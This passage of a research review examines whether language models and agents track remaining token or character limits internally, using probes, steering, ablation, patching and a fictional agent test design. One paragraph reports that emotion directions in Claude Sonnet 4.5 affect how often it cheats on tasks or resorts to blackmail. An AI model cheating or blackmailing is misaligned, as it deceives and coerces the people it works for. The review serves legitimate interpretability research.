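Another option is to stop updating the counter, which catches agents that only reread the last figure. The same test in the negotiations would show "60 seconds left" at every turn. If that produced as many deals as the real countdown, the falling numbers would not explain the improvement.

No published study appears to have run the full test on language-model agents. The closest evidence comes from Cognition's larger nominal window for Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's warning about task-budget countdowns that fall too fast. Both suggest that Claude models follow the figure they are given, but neither company reports how much the models' behaviour changed.

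## Reading remaining length and progress from hidden states

A false counter can show that an agent acts on the figure it reads, but the model might still represent a separate figure internally. Researchers look for one by training probes on the model's hidden states. These probes have found signals that predict how much more a model will write, but no published study appears to have used them to look for how much of its budget is left.

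### How a linear probe works

A linear probe estimates a quantity from a hidden state by multiplying each number in the state by a weight and adding up the results, plus a constant. To train one to estimate remaining length, researchers record many of a model's responses and label each token with the number of tokens that followed it. They adjust the probe's weights to minimize the average squared error, without changing the model. Then they test the probe on responses they held out of training.

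Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, illustrate the scoring with an invented four-token answer:

| Tokens really left | Constant | Countdown | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Average error | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The constant is the median for the whole dataset, which is the best guess if every guess must be the same. The countdown estimates the length once, at the end of the prompt, and subtracts one for each token after that. If a probe beats the constant, the hidden states contain some information about length. If it also beats the countdown, some of that information probably appeared after the response began.

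### A readable quantity that the model doesn't use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show that a model can contain information it apparently doesn't use. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. The textbook method first divides the number by a power of the base. Linear probes could read this quotient almost perfectly (R² = 0.96) at the input position that specifies which digit to find.

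Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that place with the corresponding information from another problem. When the other problem had a different number or base, its quotient differed too, but the network's answers never changed. When the other problem required a different digit, the network gave that problem's answer 99.8% of the time. The output evidently used only the digit's position from there, although the quotient was also available.

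Probes could read some of these quantities nearly as easily before the network was trained as afterward. An untrained network mixes its inputs together but doesn't erase them, so a probe can often recover simple functions of them. An agent's hidden states will also contain information about its position in the transcript and the numbers in its prompt, whether or not the agent uses that information to manage its resources.

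### Predicting the number of tokens left

For a response of T tokens, the target of Merzouk and colleagues' probe at token t is r_t = T − t. They tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. Two of their seven datasets ask the model to count up to a number or down from it, so the prompt fixes the length. The other five contain school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), problems that take longer reasoning (OpenThoughts-1k) and trivia (TriviaQA). The table shows the average errors for Llama, in tokens:

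| Dataset | Constant | Countdown | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The probe had a lower error than the constant in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its error was more than a token lower than the countdown's in 13 of them and more than a token higher in five. In a single run on the larger Qwen3-32B, the probe's error on GSM8K was 32.8 tokens, compared with 85.8 for the constant, so the signal isn't limited to small models.

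An error of 37 tokens is large when Llama's GSM8K answers average about 230, but some error is unavoidable because the model can answer the same question at different lengths. When Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question, answer lengths differed from the question's median by 30 to 35 tokens on average. A predictor given only the prompt can't have a lower average error than that. Their separate probe at the end of the prompt had an error of 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for the constant prediction.

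About half of that improvement could come from superficial features, because a simple regression using only the question's length and words had an error of 50.5 tokens. The hidden states therefore contain more information than these features do, though a better text-only predictor might narrow the gap.

Merzouk and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels, to check that a probe with so many weights couldn't fit arbitrary labels. One version shuffled labels only within each response, so the probe could learn the response's overall length but not how far along each token was. That probe's error was 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the probe trained on unshuffled labels in the same run. Most of the normal probe's accuracy during a response therefore depends on detecting how far along the response is.

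The countdown is also a weaker baseline than it looks. If it predicts a 200-token response and the response is still going at token 250, it predicts zero remaining tokens, even though the response is unfinished. A probe could beat it just by learning how many tokens usually remain in responses that reach that length. A fairer baseline would be fitted to past responses to predict the remaining length from both the prompt-based estimate and the current position.

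### What the probe responds to

A probe might learn patterns specific to one dataset, so Merzouk and colleagues also tested each probe on other datasets. Probes trained on natural-language tasks beat the new dataset's constant baseline in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on counting tasks beat it in only 2 of 28 cases, both with probes trained on counting up and tested on counting down.

A probe's low error on its own task can be misleading. On Llama, the probe for counting down had an error of 4.1 tokens on that task but 183.8 on counting up, worse than the constant's 117.8. It could probably succeed at counting down by reading the number the model has just written, which indicates how much is left. When the model counts up, that number rises as the remainder shrinks. A probe trained on transcripts with a token counter could fail in the same way, by reading the latest counter line.

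The probe's estimate of remaining length can rise during a response. Merzouk and colleagues looked at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they backtrack. It occurred 55 times in Qwen3-4B's GSM8K answers. On average, the estimate rose by 73 tokens at these points and fell by 0.7 tokens at comparable points in other answers.

The probe's estimate may jump at "Wait" because the model revises its own forecast when it finds a mistake, or because the probe has learned that the word tends to come before a long remainder. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that a probe that simply added 70 tokens whenever the word appeared would produce the same jump. All 55 cases also came from the half of the answers where the probe was least accurate. In the example they show, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 when 802 tokens remained. Replacing "Wait" with another phrase, such as "That can't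 be right", would help show whether the jump depends on the word.

A probe may also get part of its accuracy from traces of the reasoning's first word. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that reasoning on GSM8K runs substantially longer when it begins with "Okay" or "Alright", and that the difference persists when researchers force the model to begin with a given word.

### Steering along the probe's direction

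The weights of a probe define a direction in the hidden states, and moving a state in that direction raises the probe's estimate. Merzouk and colleagues tested whether moving the states also makes the answer longer. They added a multiple of the direction to one layer's hidden states at every token while Llama answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions.

At layer 24, answers averaged 227 tokens without steering. Within the range the researchers highlight, the average rose steadily from 155 tokens at the strongest negative setting to 283 at the strongest positive one. Steering was less reliable at the other two layers. At layer 8, moderate steering towards longer answers shortened them from 232 tokens to 202, and at layer 16 the same steering made 67% of answers reach the 1,024-token cutoff. The researchers chose layer 24 and its range after seeing the results, and they didn't measure whether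 the steered answers were still correct.

They also ran no control with random directions, so an equally large push in another direction might change length too. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes steering with directions that approximate a model's path towards the end of its reasoning. This also lengthened or shortened the reasoning. Accuracy changed by about 1% at low strengths, but strong pushes towards longer reasoning produced loops. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* reports that adding or subtracting a vector similarly changes the number of reasoning tokens.

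Even if a direction has a specific effect on length, the unaltered model may not use it in ordinary generation. Merzouk and colleagues point out this limit of their experiment, which shows only that someone can control length with this direction.

### Progress as a share of the whole

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict progress through a reasoning trace instead of a number of tokens. They divided each trace into ten equal parts, and the probe had to identify which part a token came from. The traces came from three small models that each attempted about 25,000 maths problems. They kept traces longer than 16,000 tokens for a separate test.

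The best probe, on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, picked the right tenth 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the long traces, its accuracy fell to 21.2%. The best probe for DeepScaleR-1.5B fell from 30.7% to 13.1%, barely better than guessing.

A probe that relied on position would get worse in this way, because token 12,000 is near the end of a 15,000-token trace but less than halfway through a 30,000-token one. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that their labels partly reflect token position and expected length. They also compared the probes with a formula that estimates progress by dividing the current position by the average length of traces on the same benchmark. On shorter DeepScaleR traces, the formula was off by 18.5 percentage points and the best probe by 15.7. On long ones, the formula was off by 31.7 and the best probe by 32.0.

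Random variation in how a model continues probably explains little of the error. When Qwen3-4B continued eight times from the same point, the progress that each continuation implied differed from the average by only 2.7 percentage points.

A progress label also doesn't show how many tokens remain, because the halfway point of a trace has the same label whether the model has 1,000 or 10,000 tokens to go.

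These probes read single answers, whereas an agent's run also includes tool results and changes to files. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) probed agents as they edited code. The probes predicted whether the current code was correct with an AUC of up to 0.83. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The probes also predicted the outcomes of future edits better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead. This is closer to tracking an agent's progress, but it doesn't show how many steps remain.

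Agent data needs another safeguard because researchers often run the same task many times. If some of those runs are in the training data and others in the test data, a probe can score well by recognising a hard task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) avoids this by keeping all runs of a task in the same split.

### Reasoning that never finishes

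For an agent, knowing whether a response will overrun its token cap matters more than knowing its exact length. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, tried to predict overruns from the first few hundred tokens of a response. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 200 AIME problems with a cap of 10,000 tokens. In their first run, 56.5% of responses finished their reasoning, and 96.5% of those were correct. The rest hit the cap first, and only 11.5% of them were correct.

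They then repeated the run and trained probes to predict which responses would finish. At token 150, the probe on the best of the model's 28 layers had an AUC of 0.61. They also compared a probe on another layer with a baseline of seven surface features, such as repetition and uncertainty about the next token, at nine points between tokens 50 and 300. The probe beat the baseline at eight of the nine points. Its average advantage was 0.035 (p = 0.063).

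That is weak evidence. Choosing the best of 28 layers biases the result upward. The researchers also replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, which raises the score of a useless probe. With 200 responses in five test groups, such a probe would average about 0.53 if they applied this to the mean, or 0.58 if they applied it to each group. They also had the model always choose its most likely next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition, so some of the endless reasoning may come from that setting.

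Merzouk and colleagues excluded responses that were unfinished at 1,024 tokens. For Llama, this removed less than 1% of answers on GSM8K, about 15% on MATH and 31% to 37.5% on OpenThoughts-1k. The remaining data contain no overruns, and the researchers note that their results don't address "whether the model can tell that its generation will overrun".

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) shows how to keep such responses in the data by treating them as medical researchers treat patients who are still alive when a study ends. If a response stops at a cap of 4,096 tokens, its full length is unknown but must be greater than 4,096. For a finished response, training raises the probability the predictor gives to the actual length. For an unfinished one, it raises the total probability given to all lengths beyond the cap. Jiang and colleagues predict length from the text of the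 question, but the same method could train a probe on hidden states.

### A probe for the remaining allowance

Even if a probe predicted every overrun, that would not show that the model knows its limit, because the researchers supply the cap when they label the data. Both probe studies with a cutoff also used the same cap for every run, so a probe for the remaining allowance could succeed by reading only the current position.

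To separate the two, an experimenter can replay the same recorded response with different limits in the prompt. Replaying a text gives the same hidden states as generating it from the same prompt, so the method needs no new responses. Each limit should be stated in the same number of tokens so that later positions don't shift. The response and its positions are then identical across replays, so any difference in the hidden states must come from the limit. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) uses similar pairs, in which a sentence ends with either "this afternoon" or "in five years".

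A linear probe can appear to find a remaining allowance that the model never computes. That allowance is the limit minus the tokens used, and the probe can do the subtraction itself. If the model stores the stated limit and its position in separate parts of its hidden state and never combines them, a probe trained at every position would still learn to subtract one from the other.

One way to avoid this is to train the probe at a single position and then test it at a later one. Suppose the experimenter trains it at token 1,000, with limits of 3,000 and 5,000. The correct values there are 2,000 and 4,000:

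| What the hidden state carries | Readings at token 1,000 | Readings at token 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 3,000 for both limits | 3,000 for both limits |
| The stated limit, with or without the position | 2,000 and 4,000 | 2,000 and 4,000 |
| The remaining allowance | 2,000 and 4,000 | 1,000 and 3,000 |

The readings should fall by about one per token only if they come from a state that the model updates. They could also drift because the text changes, so the experimenter should check for the same fall across many different texts.

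The limit may also affect how long an answer the model plans to write, and the probe might read that planned length instead of the allowance. Testing with generous limits helps to rule this out. If a task takes 500 tokens, raising the limit from 20,000 to 40,000 roughly doubles the allowance but shouldn't change the planned length.

Next, the experimenter can check whether the probe works for limits that weren't in its training data. After training it on limits of 3,000, 5,000 and 9,000, they could test it on 4,000, 7,000 and 12,000, and also word the limits in unfamiliar ways. Without this check, they can't rule out that the probe has only learned to recognise a few prompts.

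If the prompt includes a counter, the probe may only be reading the latest figure. Its readings would then stay the same between counter lines, whereas they would fall if the model were tracking what remains. The experimenter should replace the counter lines with neutral lines of equal length and check whether the readings still fall.

The model must also respond to limits. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models largely ignore budget statements unless trained on them, so a failed probe on an untrained model would be unsurprising. The model that Aggarwal and Welleck trained to follow a stated length is a better subject, but it was trained to use its whole budget, so the length it still needs is nearly the same as the length it has left. The model that Wen and colleagues trained with inserted budget markers would suit the test without a counter.

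A probe should also be able to recover a quantity known to be in the activations. *ChronoState* (2026) describes a model that receives elapsed time as a number fed into its activations, not through the text. An experimenter could supply the remaining allowance in the same way and check that the probe recovers it.

Some internal signals respond to a shrinking budget without measuring how much is left. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to desperation. It became active deep into a coding session, when the model noticed that it was quickly using up its token budget. It also rose as the model repeatedly failed a programming task. A probe for this pattern might distinguish nearly empty budgets from full ones, but it would probably be wrong when the agent was struggling with plenty of tokens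 left.

The closest published work seems to be *LARFT* (2026), which probes models trained to follow length instructions. At the first token of a response, its eventual length became readable at around layer 10, while at the last token it was already readable in the early layers. This suggests that planning a length and registering how much text there is may rely on different parts of the network. But both probes predicted the response's actual length, so in a model that follows its instructions, the first probe could succeed by detecting the requested number from the prompt. The study also didn't probe between the first and last tokens, so it can't show whether the models track their remaining length as they write.

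## Testing whether a model uses an internal count of a limit

A probe can show that a quantity can be read from a model's hidden states, but testing whether the model uses that quantity requires changing the hidden states and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The most thorough study of this kind concerns a very small limit, the width of a line of text.

### Ablation, patching and steering

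Experimenters mostly change hidden states in one of three ways. Ablation removes information, for example by zeroing the part of a state that lies along certain directions. Patching replaces part of a state with the corresponding part from another run. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the state.

A change in behaviour after steering shows only that the direction can affect the output, not that the model normally uses it. The experiments on steering answer length also show no more than this. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) gives an example from rhyming verse. Steering could make open models write a chosen word, but only when applied at the last token before that word. In unsteered runs, the features involved (directions that stand for particular words) were inactive at that token, so the models had not been using them there.

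Ablation is better evidence of reliance because it removes something the model already has. If an agent relies on an internal signal of its remaining tokens, removing that signal should make the agent stop at the wrong time. Ablation can also damage unrelated processing, so experimenters compare it with removing the same number of random directions and check that other outputs stay intact.

An intervention may have no effect because it was made in the wrong place. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items. In six open models, Dai and Fan could read the count at the last token of the prompt, but changing it there almost never changed the answer. Shifting the count at all the item positions, from the middle layers onwards, changed the answer in three of the six.

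### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to break a line

Old emails, source code and court rulings often wrap their text at a fixed width. To continue such a document, a model has to predict where each line ends, although its tokens aren't labelled with their length in characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the breaks well by the third line.

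In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum". In a second version the atomic number is 50, so the next word should be "tin":

| Quantity | Next word "aluminum." | Next word "tin." |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | 50 | 50 |
| Characters used | 42 | 42 |
| Characters left | 8 | 8 |
| Next word, with its space and full stop | 10 | 5 |
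| Correct choice | Break the line | Write the word |

The model computes how many characters are left and how long the next word is, then compares them. These are a remaining allowance and a remaining need, though the need covers only one word.

**The running count.** Attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. Heads in the first layer roughly multiply the number of tokens by an average length of four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the result. The model makes a new estimate at each token instead of adding to a stored total. A linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). A set of probes for the individual counts from 1 to 150 has a typical error of 5 characters.

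No instruction states the line width, so the model infers it from earlier lines. At each line break, it stores the length of the line that just ended. In the example, the two earlier lines have 49 and 47 characters. Adding the next word, "the", to the first line would have brought it to 53, so the width must be between 49 and 52. At a width of 52, "aluminum." would just fit. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines several lines into one estimate.

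Other heads compare the count with the line width to find how much space is left. An attention head compares two vectors by their inner product. If the count and width were single numbers, their product would grow as either one grew, so it wouldn't show how close they were. The model instead places the counts along a curve in about six dimensions. In a simplified version with a circle, where each character is worth 2 degrees, a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. A head that rotates every count by 16 degrees lines the two up, so it responds most strongly when 8 characters are left, whatever the width.

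In the model's ordinary hidden states, the direction representing a character count is only weakly aligned with the direction representing an equal line width, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that one attention head rotates these representations so that the similarity rises to nearly 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. That head's output alone does not distinguish 5 characters left from 17, but the combined output of several heads with different rotations can.

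Late in the network, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the expected next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Using only this boundary, the researchers predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91. In the "aluminum" example, the most influential feature activates when the next word would overrun the line. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers the probability of "aluminum".

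### Changing the count and watching the line break

Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions that carry the running count in one early layer. The model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also ablated random directions.

They also replaced the count with a false one. At the end of the "aluminum" line, they subtracted the average hidden state for 42 characters and added the average for another number. To keep the counts consistent, they set the one at the previous word, "also", six characters lower. Changing six dimensions in three early layers was enough to change whether the model broke the line. If the false count is 20, for example, the line seems to have 30 characters left, and "aluminum." fits easily.

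Swapping the space left in the same way also changed the decision, which shows that the result of comparing the count with the width affects the output too. This swap is informative because a model could in principle react to a high count without making that comparison.

These experiments meet Harding's criterion of use about as well as any published work on limits. The effect is confined to line breaks, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain it. The count also rises with every token and helps determine the next action, so it is an explicit model of a limit in the sense defined earlier.

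### Text that makes the model miscount

If a model relies on a count, corrupting that count should produce a predictable mistake. Gurnee and colleagues found such a case by examining what else the counting heads do. In git diffs, which list changes to code, the characters "@@" mark a header, and a reader might want to count from there instead of from the start of the line. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to "@@" instead.

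When the researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" text, where it has no meaning, those heads also attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. The researchers call such cases "visual illusions", after drawings that make people misjudge the length of a line.

They then inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Before the insertions, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered that probability moderately and left the line break as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those were delimiters or pieces of code. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

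The illusion also works when the prompt asks directly which of two texts is shorter. The model tends to pick the one containing "@@", unless the part after the "@@" is longer than the other text. This is the error one would expect from a count that starts in the wrong place, not from a general loss of accuracy.

This is good evidence that the model can misrepresent the length of a line. To complete Harding's test for error, the researchers would also have to restore the true count after an "@@". They don't report doing this. If the line break then returned, that would show the miscount had caused the mistake.

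### Open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the line-breaking test on five families of open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table compares how often some of the models predicted a line break correctly with how well a linear probe could read the running count:

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe score (R²) | Layer with the best score |
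|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |

The two Pythia models show why a probe score can't replace a test of whether a model uses the count. A probe reads the count slightly better from the smaller model, but that model predicts far fewer of the breaks. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the largest GPT-2 model is bigger than both and predicts only 19.7% of the breaks. T-Tech suspects that the training data explains it.

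The results differ from Anthropic's on where the count is. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the count is already clear after the first two layers, but none of the open models had its best layer that early. T-Tech made no interventions. All its lines also had the same width, so the study can't separate a count of characters used from a count of characters left.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. The count lies mostly in three directions at layer 5. Removing them sharply increased the model's line-breaking error, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. This reproduces the main ablation result in a model from a different developer.

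Correcting the count was less successful. When Todd and colleagues patched improved counts from either of two trained models into the original model, its average error in placing line breaks fell only from 13.5 characters to 12.9. The trained models' own average errors were 4.6 characters for the one trained on line-breaking and 7.3 for the one trained only to arrange its internal counts along a neater curve, with no reward for correct breaks.

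Llama therefore seems to depend on the count, but inaccuracy in those three directions causes few of its mistakes. The training must have improved something else as well. Patching in other directions or later layers recovered much of the gain, so the three corrected directions probably don't fully describe what the model uses.

### Patching in a different limit

A stronger test changes only the limit, not the text. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, did this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Its sentence lengths were almost always exact up to ten words, but at 24 words the typical error was just under four words.

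If the model began its six-word and ten-word sentences with the same five words, the researchers would stop the ten-word sentence after those words and replace the hidden state that carries the requested length with the one from the six-word prompt. Such patches made the final word much more likely to come next. The text and position were the same with and without the patch, so the patched length must have caused the change. The patch worked only up to layer 18, where three attention heads read the requested length. Their combined output grows steadily as the sentence approaches its end.

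The model also infers unstated limits. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of 30 to 50 characters, followed by a third. They replaced the model's internal states at the ends of the first two strings with states from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as if the first two had actually been short.

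The heads compare position and length along matching curves, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also respond near the ends of embedded tweets, table cells and cryptographic hashes. The researchers selected these examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so the examples are weaker evidence that the model uses the same mechanism everywhere. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Claude study, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

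### When a count starts to matter

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines of one fixed width. Early in training, ablating the directions for the character count had no effect. Later, as the counts settled into an ordered curve, the same ablation did more and more harm and made the model less likely to predict line breaks. The curve appeared at about the time the model became accurate.

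The experiment distinguishes between whether a single model has certain directions and whether it depends on them. A researcher studying an agent trained with a token budget could make the same distinction using copies saved at different stages of training. If a probe reads the remaining allowance equally well in every copy, but ablation impairs only the later ones, training has taught the model to use a signal it already had. However, Chaudhari's model could succeed by counting alone, without representing the limit separately, because the width never varied.

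### The "desperate" direction and the token budget

None of these limits ends an agent's run. Anthropic saw the "desperate" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 become active when the model noticed its heavy token use, which is the closest finding about a model's internals for a limit that does end a run.

To derive such directions, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the hidden states across its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns in emotionally neutral text. The resulting "desperate" direction gives more weight to words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt".

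The observed link between the direction and the budget is only a correlation. The direction became active after the model had noticed its token use, so it can't explain how the model knew. Repeated failures also activate the direction, and they are common late in a long session anyway.

The steering experiments concern other behaviour. In one, the model chose between pairs of activities while the researchers steered its hidden states on the words describing some of them. Steering towards "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. The researchers also report that emotion directions affect how often the model cheats on tasks or resorts to blackmail. These results show that the directions can change what Sonnet 4.5 does, but not that a shrinking budget changes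 its behaviour through the "desperate" direction. To test that, an experimenter could ablate the direction during long sessions and check whether the agent still rushes or wraps up.

Even a positive result would not show that the direction keeps a running count of the remaining budget. The researchers found that emotion directions respond to numbers, such as the dose in an otherwise unchanged message about taking a painkiller. A low number in a counter line could also activate the direction, in which case the model would only be reacting to the number in its context. They also found that these directions reflect whatever is relevant at the current token and do not by themselves hold a lasting state, so the signal might fade as soon as the agent turned to something else, even with the budget still nearly used up.

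### From a hundred characters to 200,000 tokens

The line-breaking study shows that a language model can learn to infer a limit, track how much of it is used and act on how much remains. How far this result applies to an agent's own limits depends on what the two cases have in common.

A line of 150 characters is about 37 tokens long, and a 200,000-token window is more than 5,000 times that. An error of 5 characters in 150 would be proportional to an error of about 6,700 tokens in the window, which is accurate enough for an agent to decide when to save its work. But nobody has shown that the mechanism works at that scale, and Llama's line-breaking errors already grew with line width.

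Models cannot count exactly that far. Dai and Fan tested 205 models on sequences of identical items, and the median model lost count at 50. The best reached 627. Turning reasoning on did not change the median. But an agent needs only a rough count, and its transcript has many landmarks that a sequence of identical items lacks. In five of the six open models that Dai and Fan examined internally, a signal in the early layers kept rising with the true count just past the length where the answers went wrong, though at 30% to 50% of its earlier rate. They measured this only up to 1.2 times the length where the errors began.

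A model also learns a line width differently from a context window limit. Each finished line shows the width again, and training on each line break corrects the model's count. An agent's transcript contains no earlier runs that ended at the edge of the window, so the agent has to get the limit from the prompt, a counter or training. Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole run, which probably teaches counting much less effectively than thousands of line breaks do.

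A counter makes the agent's task easier because the model only has to compare two written numbers instead of counting. The comparison might use a mechanism like the boundary heads, or it might work like ordinary arithmetic. Researchers could apply Dunefsky and colleagues' patching method here directly, by swapping the state that carries a stated budget while keeping the rest of the transcript the same.

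The evidence is least informative about deadlines, because a text contains its characters but may not show how many seconds have passed. Without timestamps or other time cues, even a model with a perfect internal counter could not track elapsed time.

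## A worked test of one agent, from design to verdict

Outsiders who reach a model only through a provider's API can control the prompt, the limit and the counter, but they can't probe or patch the model. The following example shows how much they could learn by controlling those three things. The agent, its tasks and its results are fictional.

A coding agent has to port 40 functions from an old software library to a new one. Each function takes about 4,000 tokens, so the whole job needs about 160,000, more than any limit in the test allows. This means the agent always has more work to spend tokens on, but it can stop after any function and leave working code. The test uses 120 such jobs, each in a different code repository, and a harness that never compacts the transcript.

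### Choosing the conditions

The harness enforces a real limit of 60,000 or 120,000 tokens. The prompt states a limit of 60,000, a limit of 120,000, or none. In some runs, a counter line after each tool call gives the tokens used so far, showing either the true count or 1.5 times the true count. Other runs have no counter. The counter never mentions the limit, so the experimenter can vary the stated limit and the counter separately. Runs without a stated limit or a counter get a neutral sentence of similar length as a placebo.

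This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, but seven are enough.

Most combinations with the short real limit add no information. The agent can't see the real limit, so its first 60,000 tokens should look the same whether the harness will stop it at 60,000 or at 120,000. The experimenter can use the longer limit and save a copy of the code at 60,000 tokens to see what the agent would have produced under the shorter one. The experimenter keeps one short-limit condition, with no stated limit and no counter, as a check. If the agent behaves differently there before it reaches 60,000 tokens, information about the real limit is leaking to it.

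When the real limit is long, the experimenter can drop the two conditions that show a counter but state no limit, because the agent has nothing to compare the counter's reading with. The wrong counter needs to be tested with only one stated limit, and the long one is the better choice because the counter's error can grow larger.

Many benchmarks use the same limit as both the stated one and the real one. In the tool-free part of *R³-Bench* (2026), which tests how models divide a budget among several problems, the API enforces the token budget given in the prompt. Claude's task budgets are advisory, so the stated limit can differ from the enforced one. Anthropic's sample code sets both the total and the remaining tokens, so an experimenter could also misstate how many tokens remain.

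### What each kind of agent would do

The three imaginary agents from earlier would behave differently in these conditions. The habitual stopper wraps up after 54,000 tokens whatever it reads. The cue reactor wraps up when the counter reaches 90% of the stated limit, and otherwise keeps working. The tracker also wraps up at 90%, but it relies on its own count. The table shows where each would stop, in thousands of tokens:

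| Real limit | Stated limit | Counter | Habitual stopper | Cue reactor | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | None | None | 54 | 120 (cutoff) | 120 (cutoff) |
| 120 | 60 | None | 54 | 120 (cutoff) | 54 |
| 120 | 120 | None | 54 | 120 (cutoff) | 108 |
| 120 | 60 | Right | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 120 | 120 | Right | 54 | 108 | 108 |
| 120 | 120 | 1.5 times too high | 54 | 72 | 108 |
| 60 | None | None | 54 | 60 (cutoff) | 60 (cutoff) |

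With a stated limit of 60,000 and a correct counter, all three stop at the same point. A tracker that relied on the incorrect counter over its own count would stop at 72,000, like the cue reactor. The two conditions that state a limit without a counter are therefore the best test of whether an agent keeps its own count.

Real agents have behaved in some of these ways. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained small Qwen models on multi-step coding tasks and told them their total and remaining budget at every turn. Agents trained only to succeed at the task used about the same amount regardless of budget. Agents that also lost reward for going over budget generally used more steps and tokens when the budget was larger. They made about 1.9 tool calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared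 with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. But every agent saw a correct counter, so the study can't distinguish a cue reactor from a tracker.

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) warned four models when their context was nearly full. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly wrapped up and gave an answer, while the other three mostly compacted their context and continued. Opus responded as a cue reactor would, but this doesn't show what it would have done without the warning.

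### Fixing the measures in advance

The experimenter chooses four measures before the first run:

- **The slope of use on the limit.** The long limit is twice the short one, so the slope for a job is the base-2 logarithm of its use under the long stated limit divided by its use under the short one. Doubling gives 1 and no change gives 0. The experimenter averages the slopes over all jobs, separately with and without a counter.
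- **The error in the reported remaining allowance.** When a run reaches 40,000 tokens, the experimenter asks a copy of the session how many more tokens it may use. The right answer is 20,000 under the short stated limit and 80,000 under the long one.
- **The share of runs with a usable result at the cutoff.** The code must build and still pass every test that it passed at the start. The cutoff here is the stated limit, or 120,000 tokens if the prompt doesn't state one.
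- **The task score.** This is the share of the 40 functions that work at the cutoff, or zero if the code doesn't build.

The measures can rank training methods differently. In Lamb and colleagues' study, one method gave agents a reward of −1 whenever they exceeded their budget. These agents generally stayed within budget most reliably, but their rate of success within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method. The average gap was only 3.3 points for agents that received no reward when they exceeded their budget.

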